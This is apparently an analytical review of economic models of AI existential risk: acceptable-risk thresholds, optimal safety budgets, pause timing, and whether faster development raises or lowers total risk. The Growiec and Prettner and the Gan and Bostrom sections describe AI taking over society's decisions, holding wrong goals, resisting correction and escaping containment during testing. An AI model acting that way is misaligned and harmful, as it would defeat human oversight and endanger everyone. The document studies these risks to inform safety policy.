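For an individual, dying of cancer and dying in an AI catastrophe are both deaths, so a planner who adds up individual risks will accept a higher risk of one to reduce the other. This explains why the acceptable risks for γ = 2 and γ = 3 are both close to 25%, although consumption matters very differently in the two cases.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes this reasoning much further. He counts only people already alive, who have about 40 years left on average. If AI far beyond human ability could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Launching it would then increase their life expectancy as long as the risk of it killing them was below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

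The 97% figure assumes that the only choices are launching immediately and never launching. When Bostrom assumes instead that safety improves over time, a delay is often better, usually one of less than ten years. His calculation also gives no weight to people who would be born later, so extinction counts only as the early death of those now living.

Better medicine is a strong argument for accepting some risk, and GATE leaves out both better medicine and catastrophe. But the large limits on acceptable risk hold only if the dangerous AI is the only way to get longer lives. If less capable systems or ordinary research could halve death rates a few decades later, taking the risk would only bring that benefit forward by those decades. Jones mentions focusing on narrower AI, for example in medical research, as one possible way to reduce the danger.

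### Counting future generations

Jones's two models give some weight to the people who would never be born after an extinction, although some critics object that such models ignore them. The planner in each model adds up the welfare of everyone alive at each date, including people born later, but discounts the future. Houlden uses one rate for how people discount their own futures and another for how a government discounts later generations, so the government can give those generations nearly full weight.

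If AI doesn't lengthen lives, giving the future more weight makes Jones's planner more cautious. When Jones lowers r from 2% to 0.55% in the case with infinite consumption, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% at γ = 2, and from 2.6% to 0.9% at γ = 3. As r approaches zero, so does the acceptable risk, because the planner would be risking an endless future for a limited improvement.

If AI also halves the death rate, the result reverses, and the acceptable risk rises above 90% even at γ = 3. Births continue at the same rate while fewer people die, so the population grows faster forever. With almost no discounting, the enormous future population outweighs nearly any immediate risk.

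Jones anticipated the objection that permanent population growth drives this result. He considered a world where the same number of people are born every year and each lives for a fixed time. Doubling life expectancy then doubles the population only once, and a planner who doesn't discount would accept a risk of up to 50%, which is much lower than 90% but still very high.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that the planner values population proportionally. *Modifying Jones' AI Dilemma Model* varies that assumption. If AI raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year, a planner who values population proportionally would accept up to a 52% risk of extinction. The limit falls to 36% if each doubling of the population adds the same amount of welfare, and to 8% in a version where extra people matter even less. Jones's original setup gives 30% in the same comparison.

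Concern for future generations is a reason for caution if AI mostly makes people richer. If AI makes it possible for many more people to live, whether to develop it faster or slower depends on whether creating those lives is worth risking the lives that would exist anyway. People disagree about this on moral grounds, and data on wages and spending can't resolve the disagreement.

### Pausing before running the AI

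Jones acknowledges that his planner cannot make AI safer. If waiting reduces the danger, delaying may be best, and the thresholds apply only once waiting no longer helps. Houlden added this possibility in two steps, assuming that AI raises growth to 30% and carries a 1% yearly risk if society starts immediately.

He first looked at a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause improved welfare only when utility curvature was low and either the planner discounted the future little or the risk fell to 0.9%. The value of the future rose by 3.27% in the best case. In other cases it fell by around 0.4% because people had to wait for the benefits of growth.

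Houlden then let the planner choose the length of the pause. In one version, the yearly risk falls by about 10% for each year of waiting, so a five-year pause cuts it from 1% to 0.6% and a 13-year pause to 0.27%. In his original table, the planner's best choice was a pause of this kind at low curvature but no pause at higher curvature.

The claim that a planner with high curvature should never pause was wrong. In August 2025, Houlden added a correction explaining that his code had found only local optimums, which beat nearby choices but not necessarily all others. He left the old table in place and linked to new code that finds pauses worthwhile in more cases.

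In one recalculated case, with γ = 2, a discount rate of 2% and a risk that falls by 10% a year, the best pause is roughly 15 years. It raises total welfare by about 1% compared with starting immediately. At a discount rate of 5%, the best pause is only two to three years and brings almost no gain. A planner as impatient as GATE's would therefore have little reason to wait in this example, even when the calculation includes extinction.

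The pause helps only because Houlden assumes that it makes AI safer. He points out that waiting alone is unlikely to make it safer, and that a pause would have to come with investment in safety research. His model doesn't include the cost of that research or let the planner choose how much to fund. It also leaves out the value of learning during the pause whether AI is dangerous, which could justify waiting even if AI got no safer.

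## How much of the budget should go to reducing the risk

GATE's planner spends its whole AI budget on making AI more capable, because the model has no item for safety. If the planner could also spend to reduce the risk of catastrophe, the model would need a sixth use of output, covering safety research and other precautions. How much to spend on it depends on the value of survival, which economists have a standard method for estimating, and on how much risk a dollar removes, for which they have no comparable method.

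### The price of a 1% risk

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) begins with a comparison to Covid-19. The United States gave up economic activity worth about 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3%. Many experts think AI is at least that dangerous over the next decade or two, so Jones suggests that a similar effort could be worthwhile. But the comparison describes how people responded to Covid-19, and he sees little reason to think that 4% was the best amount.

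His second argument uses the usual American value of about $10 million per life, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth:

1% × $10 million = $100,000 per person

GDP per person is about $85,000, so Americans should be willing to give up more than a year's output to remove a 1% risk of extinction. If the risk falls within the next twenty years, they could spread the spending over that period at a little over 5% of GDP a year. This estimate includes only Americans alive today. It is also an upper limit, because it assumes the money removes the whole risk.

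### Adding effectiveness

Jones then builds a model in which money removes only part of the risk. A planner divides income y between consumption and a safety budget x for about ten years. At the end of this period, humanity either dies out or survives for good. The planner maximises:

u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

δ(x) = (1 − φ) × δ0 + φ × δ0 × e^(−αx)

V is the welfare people can expect if they survive, and β discounts it. δ0 is the risk of extinction if nobody spends anything, and φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove. α describes how quickly spending removes it. Jones sets α using ξ, the fraction of the removable risk that would disappear if society spent a whole year's GDP on reducing it.

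In the baseline, δ0 is 1% and both φ and ξ are one half, so spending a full year's GDP lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%. The best plan is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. If the planner also cares about as many future people as are alive now, the best share rises to 29.5%.

Because nobody knows the right inputs, Jones ran the model 10 million times with random values. The risk ranged from 0% to 2%, the removable share from 0% to 100%, and ξ from 0% to 99%. The average optimal budget was 8.1% of GDP. In 65% of the runs it was at least 1% of GDP, which for the United States is more than $310 billion a year (Gilson, 2026). In 33% it was zero, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. When he raised the maximum risk to 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of runs with zero spending fell to 13%.

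### Ten years of spending at one year's cost

These shares look too high for Jones's own inputs. In the baseline, spending a year's GDP on reducing the risk costs each American $85,000 and lowers their risk of death by 0.25 percentage points. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth only $25,000, so the planner should reject the spending. Yet optimal spending in the model is about 1.6 times a year's GDP over the decade.

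The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. The formula uses ten years of spending to calculate how far the risk falls, but it compares the value of life, measured in years of consumption, with only one year of lost consumption. Counting all ten years makes safety ten times as expensive, so Jones's answer for a risk of 0.5% becomes the answer for a risk of 5%. The last column below includes this correction, and the 5% and 10% rows are new calculations with his formula.

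| Risk if nobody spends anything | Optimal share of GDP a year, Jones's formula | Optimal share if all ten years' costs count |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.3% | 0% |
| 1% (baseline) | 15.8% | 0% |
| 2% | 23.2% | 0% |
| 5% | 33% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 40% | 15.8% |

With the correction, spending becomes worthwhile once the risk exceeds about 2.4%. By a rough calculation, any spending would still be worthwhile in only about 15% of the random runs when the risk is at most 2%, and in about half when it can reach 10%. So the conclusion that most scenarios justify spending at least 1% of GDP doesn't seem to hold for the low risks Jones assumes. It would hold in the baseline for people who accept the 5% risk from the survey of AI researchers he cites, and it could hold at lower risks for people who value future generations. With as many future people as present ones, the corrected budget at a 1% risk is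 2.7% of GDP.

### How doom could happen in Growiec and Prettner's model

*The Economics of p(doom)*, which Growiec and Prettner last revised in April 2026, considers transformative AI, meaning AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. In their view, the main danger begins when such AI takes over society's important decisions. They break the probability of doom into four steps:

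p(doom) = p1 × p2 × p3 + p1 × p2 × (1 − p3) × p4

Here p1 is the chance that transformative AI arrives, p2 the chance that it then takes over, and p3 the chance that its goals are wrong from the start. Even an AI with good goals may pursue them badly as the world changes, and p4 is the chance that it can't then be corrected (that it is "non-corrigible"). If all four are 50%, the probability of doom is 19%. Growiec and Prettner know of no expert estimates for the separate steps, so they offer their own values only as illustrations.

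The possible catastrophes differ in timing. An AI that cares nothing for people might kill them at once by taking the energy and materials they need. An AI whose goal is too narrow to include something essential, such as fresh water, might do damage only once technology allows it to. Side effects of rapid growth could build up slowly, or the AI could stop working after people depend on it completely.

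The planner compares a world with this AI, where consumption grows by 30% a year, to a safe world without it, where growth is 1.75%. With a discount rate of 3% and a utility curvature of 1.5, close to GATE's, the planner wants transformative AI only if the risk of immediate extinction is below 0.28%. If extinction is certain to follow eventually, the planner wants the AI only if extinction is at least 196 years away. If the hazard rate keeps rising with the logarithm of consumption, the planner never wants the AI.

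### Why the acceptable risk is so low

The limit of 0.28% is far below the limits from Jones's earlier model. With GATE's curvature, that model gave a limit of 11%, even though AI raised growth only to 10%. The difference comes from how much a year of life is worth, not from curvature.

Growiec and Prettner assume that life has zero value when consumption is at a subsistence threshold. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times this threshold, which would make sense if consumption is in dollars and a person can survive on $1 a year. At a curvature of 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 times a year's consumption, compared with Jones's multiple of 6. The next table shows the limits recalculated with a multiple of 6 and everything else unchanged.

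| Utility curvature | Implied life-year multiple | Highest acceptable risk | Highest acceptable risk with a multiple of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 11 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 430 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 47,000 | 0.001% | 8% |

A multiple of 430 would mean that someone who consumes $47,000 a year values one more year of life at $20 million. People's choices about risky jobs and safety equipment imply a far lower value. The advice to avoid transformative AI unless it is almost perfectly safe therefore depends on where the model sets the subsistence threshold. With the more usual multiple, the planner would still reject AI at the higher levels of risk that many AI researchers estimate, but would accept a 5% risk in exchange for 30% growth.

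### What the planner would give up

In the second part of their analysis, Growiec and Prettner assume that nobody can stop transformative AI. They calculate what share of consumption the planner would give up every year, forever, to make it perfectly safe. They use log utility here because, with higher curvature, the planner would give up nearly everything.

The planner would give up 87.5% of consumption to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. This is less extreme than it sounds because an economy growing at 30% a year makes up for an eightfold cut in about seven years. The sacrifice is therefore equivalent to reaching every later level of wealth about seven years late. The planner would give up 25% to remove a 1% chance of immediate extinction and another 1% chance of extinction after fifty years. These figures depend much less on the subsistence threshold. With a multiple of 6,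 they would be 80% and 20%.

| | Jones | *The Economics of p(doom)* |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | 1%, after ten years | 10%, when AI takes over |
| What the money removes | At most half of the risk | All of the risk |
| Utility curvature | 2 | 1 |
| How long people pay | Ten years | Forever |
| Result | 15.8% of GDP a year | 87.5% of consumption a year |

The assumed risk explains most of the difference between the two results. If Growiec and Prettner's planner faced a 1% risk instead of 10%, the sacrifice would fall from 87.5% to 19%. If the money removed only half of that 1% risk, the sacrifice would fall to 10%.

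Jones fixes the value of a life at $10 million, so in his model curvature affects only how painful it is to consume less now. Lowering curvature from 2 to 1 raises his baseline budget from 15.8% to 18%. In the other model, curvature also determines how much a life is worth, so a small change in it can make the planner reject AI altogether over a risk they would otherwise readily accept.

### What a dollar of safety research buys

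The main objection to both papers is that nobody knows how much risk a dollar of safety research removes. No one has seen an AI catastrophe prevented, so there is no record to learn from. The results could range from a clever idea that removes most of the danger for a few million dollars to a trillion dollars of research that achieves nothing.

Jones answers the objection by trying nearly the whole range of possibilities. In his 2025 slides, he calls the back-of-envelope sum "incomplete so far" because it leaves out effectiveness. His random runs fill the gap by drawing effectiveness from a uniform distribution, so spending a year's GDP is as likely to remove 90% of the removable risk as 10%. The average of 8.1% therefore mostly reflects how he chose to represent ignorance. *The Economics of p(doom)* has no measure of effectiveness. Its percentages are the most a planner would pay for a guarantee,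 and no such guarantee is available, so they can't be read as budgets. Its conclusion that underinvestment in safety is "colossal" depends on the further assumption that more spending would reduce the risk.

The objection matters less for small budgets than for large ones. The lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion at $10 million each, so an extra $1 billion for safety research pays for itself if it lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 3.4 million. In Jones's baseline, the first billion lowers it by about 1 in 9 million. That isn't enough to justify the spending for the United States alone, but the spending roughly breaks even for the world as a whole if everyone's survival is worth $9,600 trillion, as in the earlier break-even example. If the initial risk is 5% instead of 1%, the same billion removes five times as much risk and is worth spending even if only American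 lives are counted.

The right budget also depends heavily on how quickly the returns to safety research diminish. In Jones's formula they barely diminish at first, so spending 2% of GDP removes almost twice as much risk as spending 1%. The corrected budget is therefore often exactly zero, because if the first billion isn't worth spending, no later billion is either. But returns to research usually diminish faster than this. In GATE, spending a hundred times as much on algorithms only doubles the rate of progress. If safety research is similar, increasing its budget from $1 billion to $310 billion would little more than double its rate of progress. The first few billion would then be well worth spending, but most of the $310 billion would achieve very little.

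Jones told Gilson that he couldn't give an exact figure, but that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now". This is a weaker claim than saying the right number is 1% of GDP, and it is much easier to defend.

### Actual spending on safety

Nobody has a complete count of what the world spends on making AI safe. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, by the software engineer Stephen McAleese, cites earlier estimates of about $9 million for 2017 and $40 million for 2019, the second covering only donors in the effective altruism movement. McAleese put worldwide spending on AI's existential risk at a little over $100 million for 2024, according to a New York Times column reprinted in DT Next as *Future-proofing*.

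Donations have grown quickly since then. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimates giving by individual funders in 2026. The total on the website of Longview, which directs donors' money, rose by $177 million in the first half of the year, a rate of about $350 million a year. Macroscopic plans to give $100 million, and SFF plans to give $20 million to $40 million. These add up to a little under $500 million, although some of the money may go to other causes and the sum leaves out several large donors.

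Governments pay for safety research too. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, which traces the field's funding, found that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. If the two are still of similar size, spending outside the AI companies is now around $1 billion a year, though that estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two. It also omits what the companies spend on their own safety teams. They don't publish those figures in a comparable form, and some of the work is hard to classify because training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell.

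Goldman Sachs Research projects $1 trillion of AI-related investment worldwide in 2026. Safety would receive about 0.1% of that. Even if the companies' own efforts raised safety spending to $5 billion, the share would be 0.5%. Actual spending is therefore close to the mix in GATE, where nothing goes to safety.

Safety spending wouldn't need to take up much of GATE's AI budget. Spending 1% of GWP on safety would use $1.1 trillion, or about 4% of the planner's $25 trillion budget. Jones suggests taxing AI chips and using the revenue for safety research, which would also make capability more expensive. A 1% tax on this year's $1 trillion of AI-related investment would raise about $10 billion, ten times the estimate of current safety spending outside the AI companies.

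## When faster development raises or lowers total risk

In most of the models so far, slowing down is safe because a world without advanced AI faces no risk of extinction. But nuclear weapons and engineered viruses already exist, and slower progress can mean more years living with them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore argue that people who care mainly about humanity's long-term survival should usually want technology to advance faster.

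### State risk and transition risk

State risk is Gan's state hazard applied to technology in general, such as the yearly chance that someone uses existing nuclear weapons. Transition risk corresponds to Gan's step hazard, such as the chance that a new kind of AI system escapes control when its makers first run it.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner begin with state risk alone. The total hazard, which determines the survival term from earlier, can be added up in two ways:

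total hazard = ∫ δ(A) dt = ∫ δ(A) / v(A) dA

A is the level of technology, δ(A) is the yearly hazard at that level, and v(A) is how fast technology advances there. The first integral sums the hazard over years, and the second sums it over technology levels. The time spent at each level is 1/v(A), so each level contributes δ(A)/v(A) to the total. Doubling the speed at every level therefore halves the total hazard, even if later levels are more dangerous.

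Suppose technology has to pass through two stages before the world becomes safe. The yearly risk of catastrophe is 0.5% in the first stage and 3% in the second.

| Path | Years in first stage | Years in second stage | Total hazard | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal speed | 20 | 10 | 0.4 | 33% |
| Double speed | 10 | 5 | 0.2 | 18% |
| Stop in the first stage, after 80 years | 80 | 0 | 0.4 | 33% and rising |

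The faster path has the higher cumulative risk until year 23. After 15 years, that risk is 18%, compared with 7% at normal speed. A planner who values only years of survival would slightly prefer the faster path, by about 2%, at a discount rate of 5%, but would prefer the slower path at 10%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology down, although caution is usually linked to concern for distant generations.

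In this model, stopping development forever makes a catastrophe certain, because any constant yearly hazard eventually produces one. Trammell and Aschenbrenner compare stopping to sending the world back to 1924. The yearly hazard may have been lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again. For the first 80 years in the example, though, stopping is safer than continuing at normal speed, and people could use that time to find a safer way forward.

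The argument also depends on development eventually reaching a safe stage. If the hazard never falls towards zero, a catastrophe happens sooner or later at any speed, so acceleration can't raise its eventual probability. Acceleration can still bring the catastrophe forward. Humanity would survive 1,000 years on average at a yearly hazard of 0.1%, but only 50 years at 2%.

### Speeding up only one technology

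The basic result applies when everything that affects the hazard speeds up together, including vaccines, monitoring and safety research. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example where it doesn't. The hazard is proportional to technology, but protective measures improve on a fixed schedule that faster technology cannot change:

hazard = h × (1 + t)^k / (1 + t)²

Here t is time in years, k describes how quickly technology advances, and h is the initial hazard. If h is 1% a year and k is 0.5, the total risk over all time is 2%. If k is 1.5, a catastrophe is certain in the long run, and the risk within the first century is 17%.

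GATE's planner is closer to this example than to a balanced acceleration, because it speeds up AI alone. Faster AI might speed up protective technology too, but GATE has no equation for that. So the basic result can't be used to defend GATE's investment figure against the objection that the model leaves out catastrophe.

### When progress itself is dangerous

Suppose instead that the yearly hazard is proportional to v^ζ, where v is the speed of progress. Doubling the speed multiplies the yearly hazard by 2^ζ but halves the time each step takes, so the total hazard is multiplied by 2^(ζ − 1). The next table applies this to the two-stage example, which has a total hazard of 0.4 at normal speed.

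| ζ | Yearly hazard at double speed | Total hazard | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (state risk only) | unchanged | 0.2 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as high | 0.28 | 25% |
| 1 | 2 times as high | 0.4 | 33% |
| 2 | 4 times as high | 0.8 | 55% |

At ζ = 1, each new technology carries a fixed risk no matter when it arrives. Trammell and Aschenbrenner compare this to Russian roulette, where pulling the trigger faster doesn't change the danger of each pull. Jones's model of AI works the same way. Stopping early avoids the risk from later technologies, but slowing down without stopping leaves the total risk unchanged. If ζ is above 1, developing several technologies at once is more dangerous than developing them one after another, perhaps because nobody has time to learn from one before starting the next.

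If both dangers exist, there is a safest speed. Take ζ = 2, and let s be the part of the total hazard that comes from state risk at normal speed and k the part that comes from transition risk. At v times normal speed, the total hazard is:

s / v + k × v

Total risk is lowest at speed v = √(s / k), where s is the state risk at normal speed and k is the risk that rises with speed. If state risk makes up nine tenths of the 0.4 total, the safest speed is three times the normal one, and if it makes up one tenth, the safest speed is a third of the normal one. In both cases, moving from normal speed to the safest speed lowers the probability of catastrophe from 33% to 21%.

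Trammell and Aschenbrenner write in the abstract of their paper's December 2025 version that the safest growth rate is "typically positive and may easily be high". A positive rate can still be far below today's. People lose this distinction when they turn the paper into advice. The business publication 2PM, in *Strategy* (2026), quotes the new version's statement that faster growth increases transition risk when ζ is above 1. It nevertheless tells executives that risk "is not eliminated by waiting" but is outrun. The newsletter Faster, please!, in *AI acceleration*, drew on the 2024 version to suggest that slowing AI may be the biggest risk. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner wrote that their result is not an argument against regulating risky technologies.

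### Safety that richer societies can afford

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main reason to expect a safe stage is that richer people will pay more for safety. In the 2024 version, a planner chooses x, the share of possible consumption that people actually enjoy, and gives up the rest to reduce the danger:

consumption = A × x

hazard = constant × A^α × x^β

In their simulation, α is 1 and β is 2. Doubling technology doubles the hazard if policy stays the same, while giving up half of consumption cuts the hazard to a quarter. A poor society gives up no consumption. As people get richer, survival gains value relative to consumption, as in Jones's model, so the planner gives up more of it. The hazard first rises and then falls, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern economists have described for pollution.

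They assume a utility curvature of 1.5, close to GATE's, and growth of 2% a year. In their model, the hazard is about 0.1% a year today and peaks in roughly 25 years, and humanity has a 65% chance of surviving forever. With a curvature of 1 or less, humanity cannot survive in the long run because the planner never becomes willing to give up enough consumption.

With these settings, the formula implies that the hazard eventually falls by just 0.4% a year, so it takes over 170 years to halve. At 30% growth it would halve in about 12 years. Faster growth therefore helps a lot if wealth makes people more careful and policy reflects that caution. A planner who expects faster growth is also more careful immediately, because there is more to lose.

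A modest acceleration has a smaller benefit. In the simulation, leaping ten years ahead today raises the chance of survival from 65% to about 65.7%. If the haste added more than about a 1.1% chance of catastrophe, the leap would lower the chance of survival overall.

Safety policy can also soften transition risk. Once the planner has started to make sacrifices, a brief acceleration lowers total risk as long as:

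ζ < 1 + β / (γ − 1)

With the simulation's numbers, the limit stays at 1 for another 25 years, until the planner starts making sacrifices, and is 5 after that. The higher limit also depends on safety measures that protect against many dangers at once. Monitoring wastewater for new viruses, for example, costs the same whether one laboratory or ten are doing risky experiments, whereas every laboratory needs its own safety equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect other plausible models to give a less favourable result.

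### Criticisms of the growth argument

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that humanity is in a temporary "time of perils" that will give way to safety. His paper *High risk, low reward* argues that reducing existential risk is less valuable when risk is high, though a safe future would weaken that conclusion. According to a *Summary* of the paper, he considered Aschenbrenner's 2020 model the best argument for a time of perils but objected that it tied risk to consumption. The most worrying dangers plausibly come from technology, and getting richer gives no strong reason to expect those dangers to decline.

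Trammell and Aschenbrenner have since made the hazard depend on technology, and they believe the new model answers the objection. It answers the point about consumption, but the hazard falls only because they assume that β is larger than α, so a society can always use new wealth to buy more safety than the new technology takes away. If β were smaller than α, a catastrophe would be unavoidable unless consumption fell to zero. They chose this assumption partly to show that survival is possible, and there is little evidence on whether it holds for AI.

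Others objected that the argument works for steady dangers but not for sudden ones. *Book Review*, a forum post, accepts it for risks such as a constant yearly chance of nuclear war but finds it less convincing for transition risks. An earlier post, *Existential risk and growth deep dive 3*, suggested making risk depend on the rate of technological change, though it noted that ideas do no damage until someone uses them. Later versions of the model include transition risk, and in them faster development can either raise or lower total risk.

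The assumption of good policy is harder to defend. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Shulman and Thornley's argument that governments do far too little about existential risk, even by conventional cost-benefit standards. They reply that slower progress would be safer overall only if policy failure were severe and lasting. That reply is fair for dangers that build up over centuries, because policy has time to catch up, but it is much weaker if the most dangerous transition could happen within a decade.

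### Waiting to learn whether AI is harmful

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a safe old technology and a new one that might be unsafe. The new technology improves faster and can be used in every sector of the economy. With some probability it will turn out to have harmful uses, and a sector that has already adopted it may be unable to switch back. The paper's example is chatbots in secondary schools, which may be impossible to remove even if they turn out to harm learning.

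Society learns by watching whether the disaster happens. If it is coming at all, it arrives at a rate λ, so each quiet year makes it less likely that it is coming. By Bayes' rule, the believed probability μ changes at the rate:

−λ × μ × (1 − μ)

Suppose people start with a 50% belief that the technology can cause a disaster, and that λ, the yearly rate of disaster if it can, is 10%. If no disaster happens, the belief falls to 27% after ten years and 12% after twenty. The planner first introduces the technology in the sectors where damage would be smallest, then adds others as the belief falls. A sector should adopt the technology once the extra output this year exceeds the chance of a disaster this year times the chance of being stuck with the technology times the loss from being stuck.

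This gives a limit on how harmful a sector's use of the technology may be. If the technology suits all sectors equally well, the limit is:

D = 1 + (ρ − g_N) × [(1 − 1/q) / (μ × λ × η) − 1 / (q × (ρ − g_O))]

D is the yearly damage after a disaster, as a multiple of the new technology's output. ρ is the discount rate, and g_N and g_O are the growth rates of the new and old technologies. q is how much more productive the new technology is than the old one, and η is the chance of being stuck.

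The table applies this formula to an economy where potential damage ranges evenly across sectors from one to two times output. The new technology starts 50% more productive, the old one grows at 1% a year, the discount rate is 5%, and η is 50%.

| Years without a disaster | Sectors adopting if the new technology grows at 2% | At 4% | At 4.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1% | 3% | under 1% |
| 5 | 11% | 8% | 1% |
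| 10 | 43% | 25% | 3% |
| 15 | 97% | 52% | 6% |
| 20 | 100% | 97% | 11% |

In the 4% case, faster growth slightly speeds up adoption in year 3, because the new technology pulls ahead of the old one sooner, but slows adoption after that. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that damage grows in proportion to the technology's capabilities, so a sector stuck with a fast-growing harmful technology suffers ever larger losses. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable relative to the next few years, so a short delay matters less. As the growth rate approaches the discount rate, adoption almost stops.

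Waiting makes sense only if the damage from the technology grows with its capability and exceeds its benefits, and if people might be unable to stop using it once they adopt it. If they could always switch back (η = 0), there would be no reason to wait.

The model also assumes that people learn equally fast however little they use the technology. Gans (2024) considers what happens if people discover AI's harms only by using it, in which case slow adoption also means slow learning. Wider use could then reveal problems sooner, especially when adoption is easy to reverse.

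The model also assumes that the danger is equally likely to cause a catastrophe in any year, but in Gan's scenario most of the hazard comes in the last three of 18 months. Someone who starts with even odds between that scenario and AI being completely safe should lower their probability for the dangerous scenario only from 50% to 41% after 15 months without a catastrophe. A good safety record with weaker systems would therefore be poor evidence that stronger ones are safe.

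### Pacing AI when nobody knows how fast safety improves

Gan examines whether a regulator can promise both that the hazard will stay at or below about 1% a month and that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months late. The regulator must choose the rules before knowing how productive safety research will be.

Without any safety knowledge, the most capable system in the scenario would have a hazard about 57 times the ceiling. Safety research would have to halve that hazard about 5.8 times to bring it down to the ceiling. Each halving takes 2.9 months with all computing power devoted to safety, so the work takes at least 17.2 months. Development can last at most 30 months, which is 18 months at full speed plus the allowed delay of 12. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no rule the regulator chooses can keep both the hazard within the ceiling and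 the delay within 12 months.

Gan's policy of safety research first and normal development afterwards can keep both promises if productivity is at least about 70% of the assumed level. Growth in computing power limits what customers lose from the delay. A laboratory that starts a year late can develop AI at the original pace with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, leaving the rest for safety and customers. At the assumed productivity, the plan with the smallest loss to customers spends 7.5 months on safety, and they lose 4.1% of the value of five years of AI services. If the regulator can count on only 70% of that productivity, the loss rises to the 13% mentioned earlier, and customers get no AI services in the first two years.

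Money and chips can't fully replace time in this model. According to the formula in *Agreements Have a Clock*, devoting all computing power to safety instead of the usual 5% makes safety knowledge grow only 2.7 times as fast. A pause can therefore reduce risk even without extra safety effort, but existing systems stay dangerous while it lasts. The next table shows the estimated effect of a single one-month pause, based on the equations and settings of both papers. The estimates assume that state and step hazard are equal at every level and that development resumes at its original pace.

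| When the pause happens | Total risk with the usual safety effort | Total risk with all computing power on safety |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | 75% | 75% |
| At the start | 72% | 67% |
| After 15 months | 74% | 70% |
| After about 17 months | 77% | 74% |

An early pause lowers the risk because existing systems pose little danger and much of the danger still lies ahead. At the start, the wait would be worthwhile even if safety research were a fiftieth as productive as assumed. About a month before the end, a pause with ordinary safety effort raises the risk, because people spend an extra month with a very dangerous system.

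The productivity figure comes from the AI Futures Project's judgement that a strict safety regime would lower the risk from 75% to about 40%. The table is therefore good evidence that the timing of a pause matters, but weak evidence about how much a real pause would achieve.

### When to launch superintelligence

Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease. Waiting may bring a better surgeon, but the patient could die first. He counts deaths from ordinary causes among the harms of waiting, which makes the background danger far larger than in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model.

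A simple rule captures the choice. Let m be the yearly hazard while waiting, and r the yearly rate at which the risk of a launch falls. If nearly all the value lies after a successful launch, the best moment comes when the launch risk has fallen to:

m / (m + r)

Bostrom credits a 2021 model by Binder with this kind of trade-off. The waiting times below assume a launch risk of 50% today. The middle column uses a 2.5% yearly chance of death, which matches Bostrom's figure of 40 years of remaining life. The right column uses only Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 0.1% yearly chance of extinction.

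| Rate at which launch risk falls | Best wait if ordinary deaths count | Best wait if only extinction counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | none | 118 years |
| 10% a year | 9 years | 39 years |
| 50% a year | 5 years | 11 years |

If ordinary deaths count, the wait is longest when safety improves at a moderate rate, because waiting is pointless when progress is very slow and a long wait is unnecessary when it is very fast. Bostrom finds the same pattern in his more detailed models. The choice of what to count matters even more. At a 10% rate of improvement, the planner launches at a 20% risk in the middle column but waits until the risk is 1% in the right column.

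Bostrom originally planned to also analyse what timing minimises existential risk, but left that for future work. When a reader worried that people would quote the paper as support for acceleration, Bostrom replied that he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct view, and that it may be part of a more plausible one.

His most detailed models separate the time before advanced AI is built from the time between building and launching it. He expects safety research to be fastest in the first weeks or months after the system is built, because researchers can then study the system itself. He expects progress to stay fast for about another year and then slow. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop AI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before launch. Sometimes it's worth developing AI faster than planned to reach the period of fast safety research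 sooner.

In his model, researchers can also test the system repeatedly. It fails each test with a probability equal to its true risk, so a system with a 20% risk still passes four times out of five. The best policy is then to launch early after repeated passes and wait longer after failures, instead of fixing a date in advance. The tests have no value if the people in charge would launch regardless of the results.

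An early pause is better in Gan's scenario, while Bostrom favours a late one. The difference depends mainly on whether researchers can safely contain a finished system while they study it, and on how much more they learn from it than from weaker systems. If containment works, most of the danger comes with the launch, and a late pause is best. If the system can escape or cause harm during testing, a late pause adds state risk at the most dangerous time.

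### What six months of acceleration would do

GATE's planner spends $25 trillion in the first year, which by the earlier rough estimate makes advanced AI arrive roughly six months sooner. Suppose advanced AI would carry a 5% risk of extinction if it arrived on the original date, and would end all other extinction risks if it went well. The effect of the earlier arrival on total risk then depends on what would have happened in those six months.

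| What would have happened in the six months | Change in total risk from arriving early |
|---|---|
| Other technologies carry a 0.1% yearly hazard, and AI gets no safer | −0.05 percentage points |
| AI gets safer at a tenth of Gan's rate | +0.3 percentage points |
| AI gets safer at Gan's rate with the usual safety effort | +3.2 percentage points |

The last two rows leave out the small saving shown in the first row. Acceleration lowers the total risk if safety improves only when capability does, for example because researchers can't learn anything useful from weaker systems. It raises the risk if safety research needs calendar time, even if that research is far less productive than Gan assumes. Even an increase of 0.3 percentage points exceeds the 0.26% that, in the earlier break-even calculation, would cancel the net gain from a year of faster automation.

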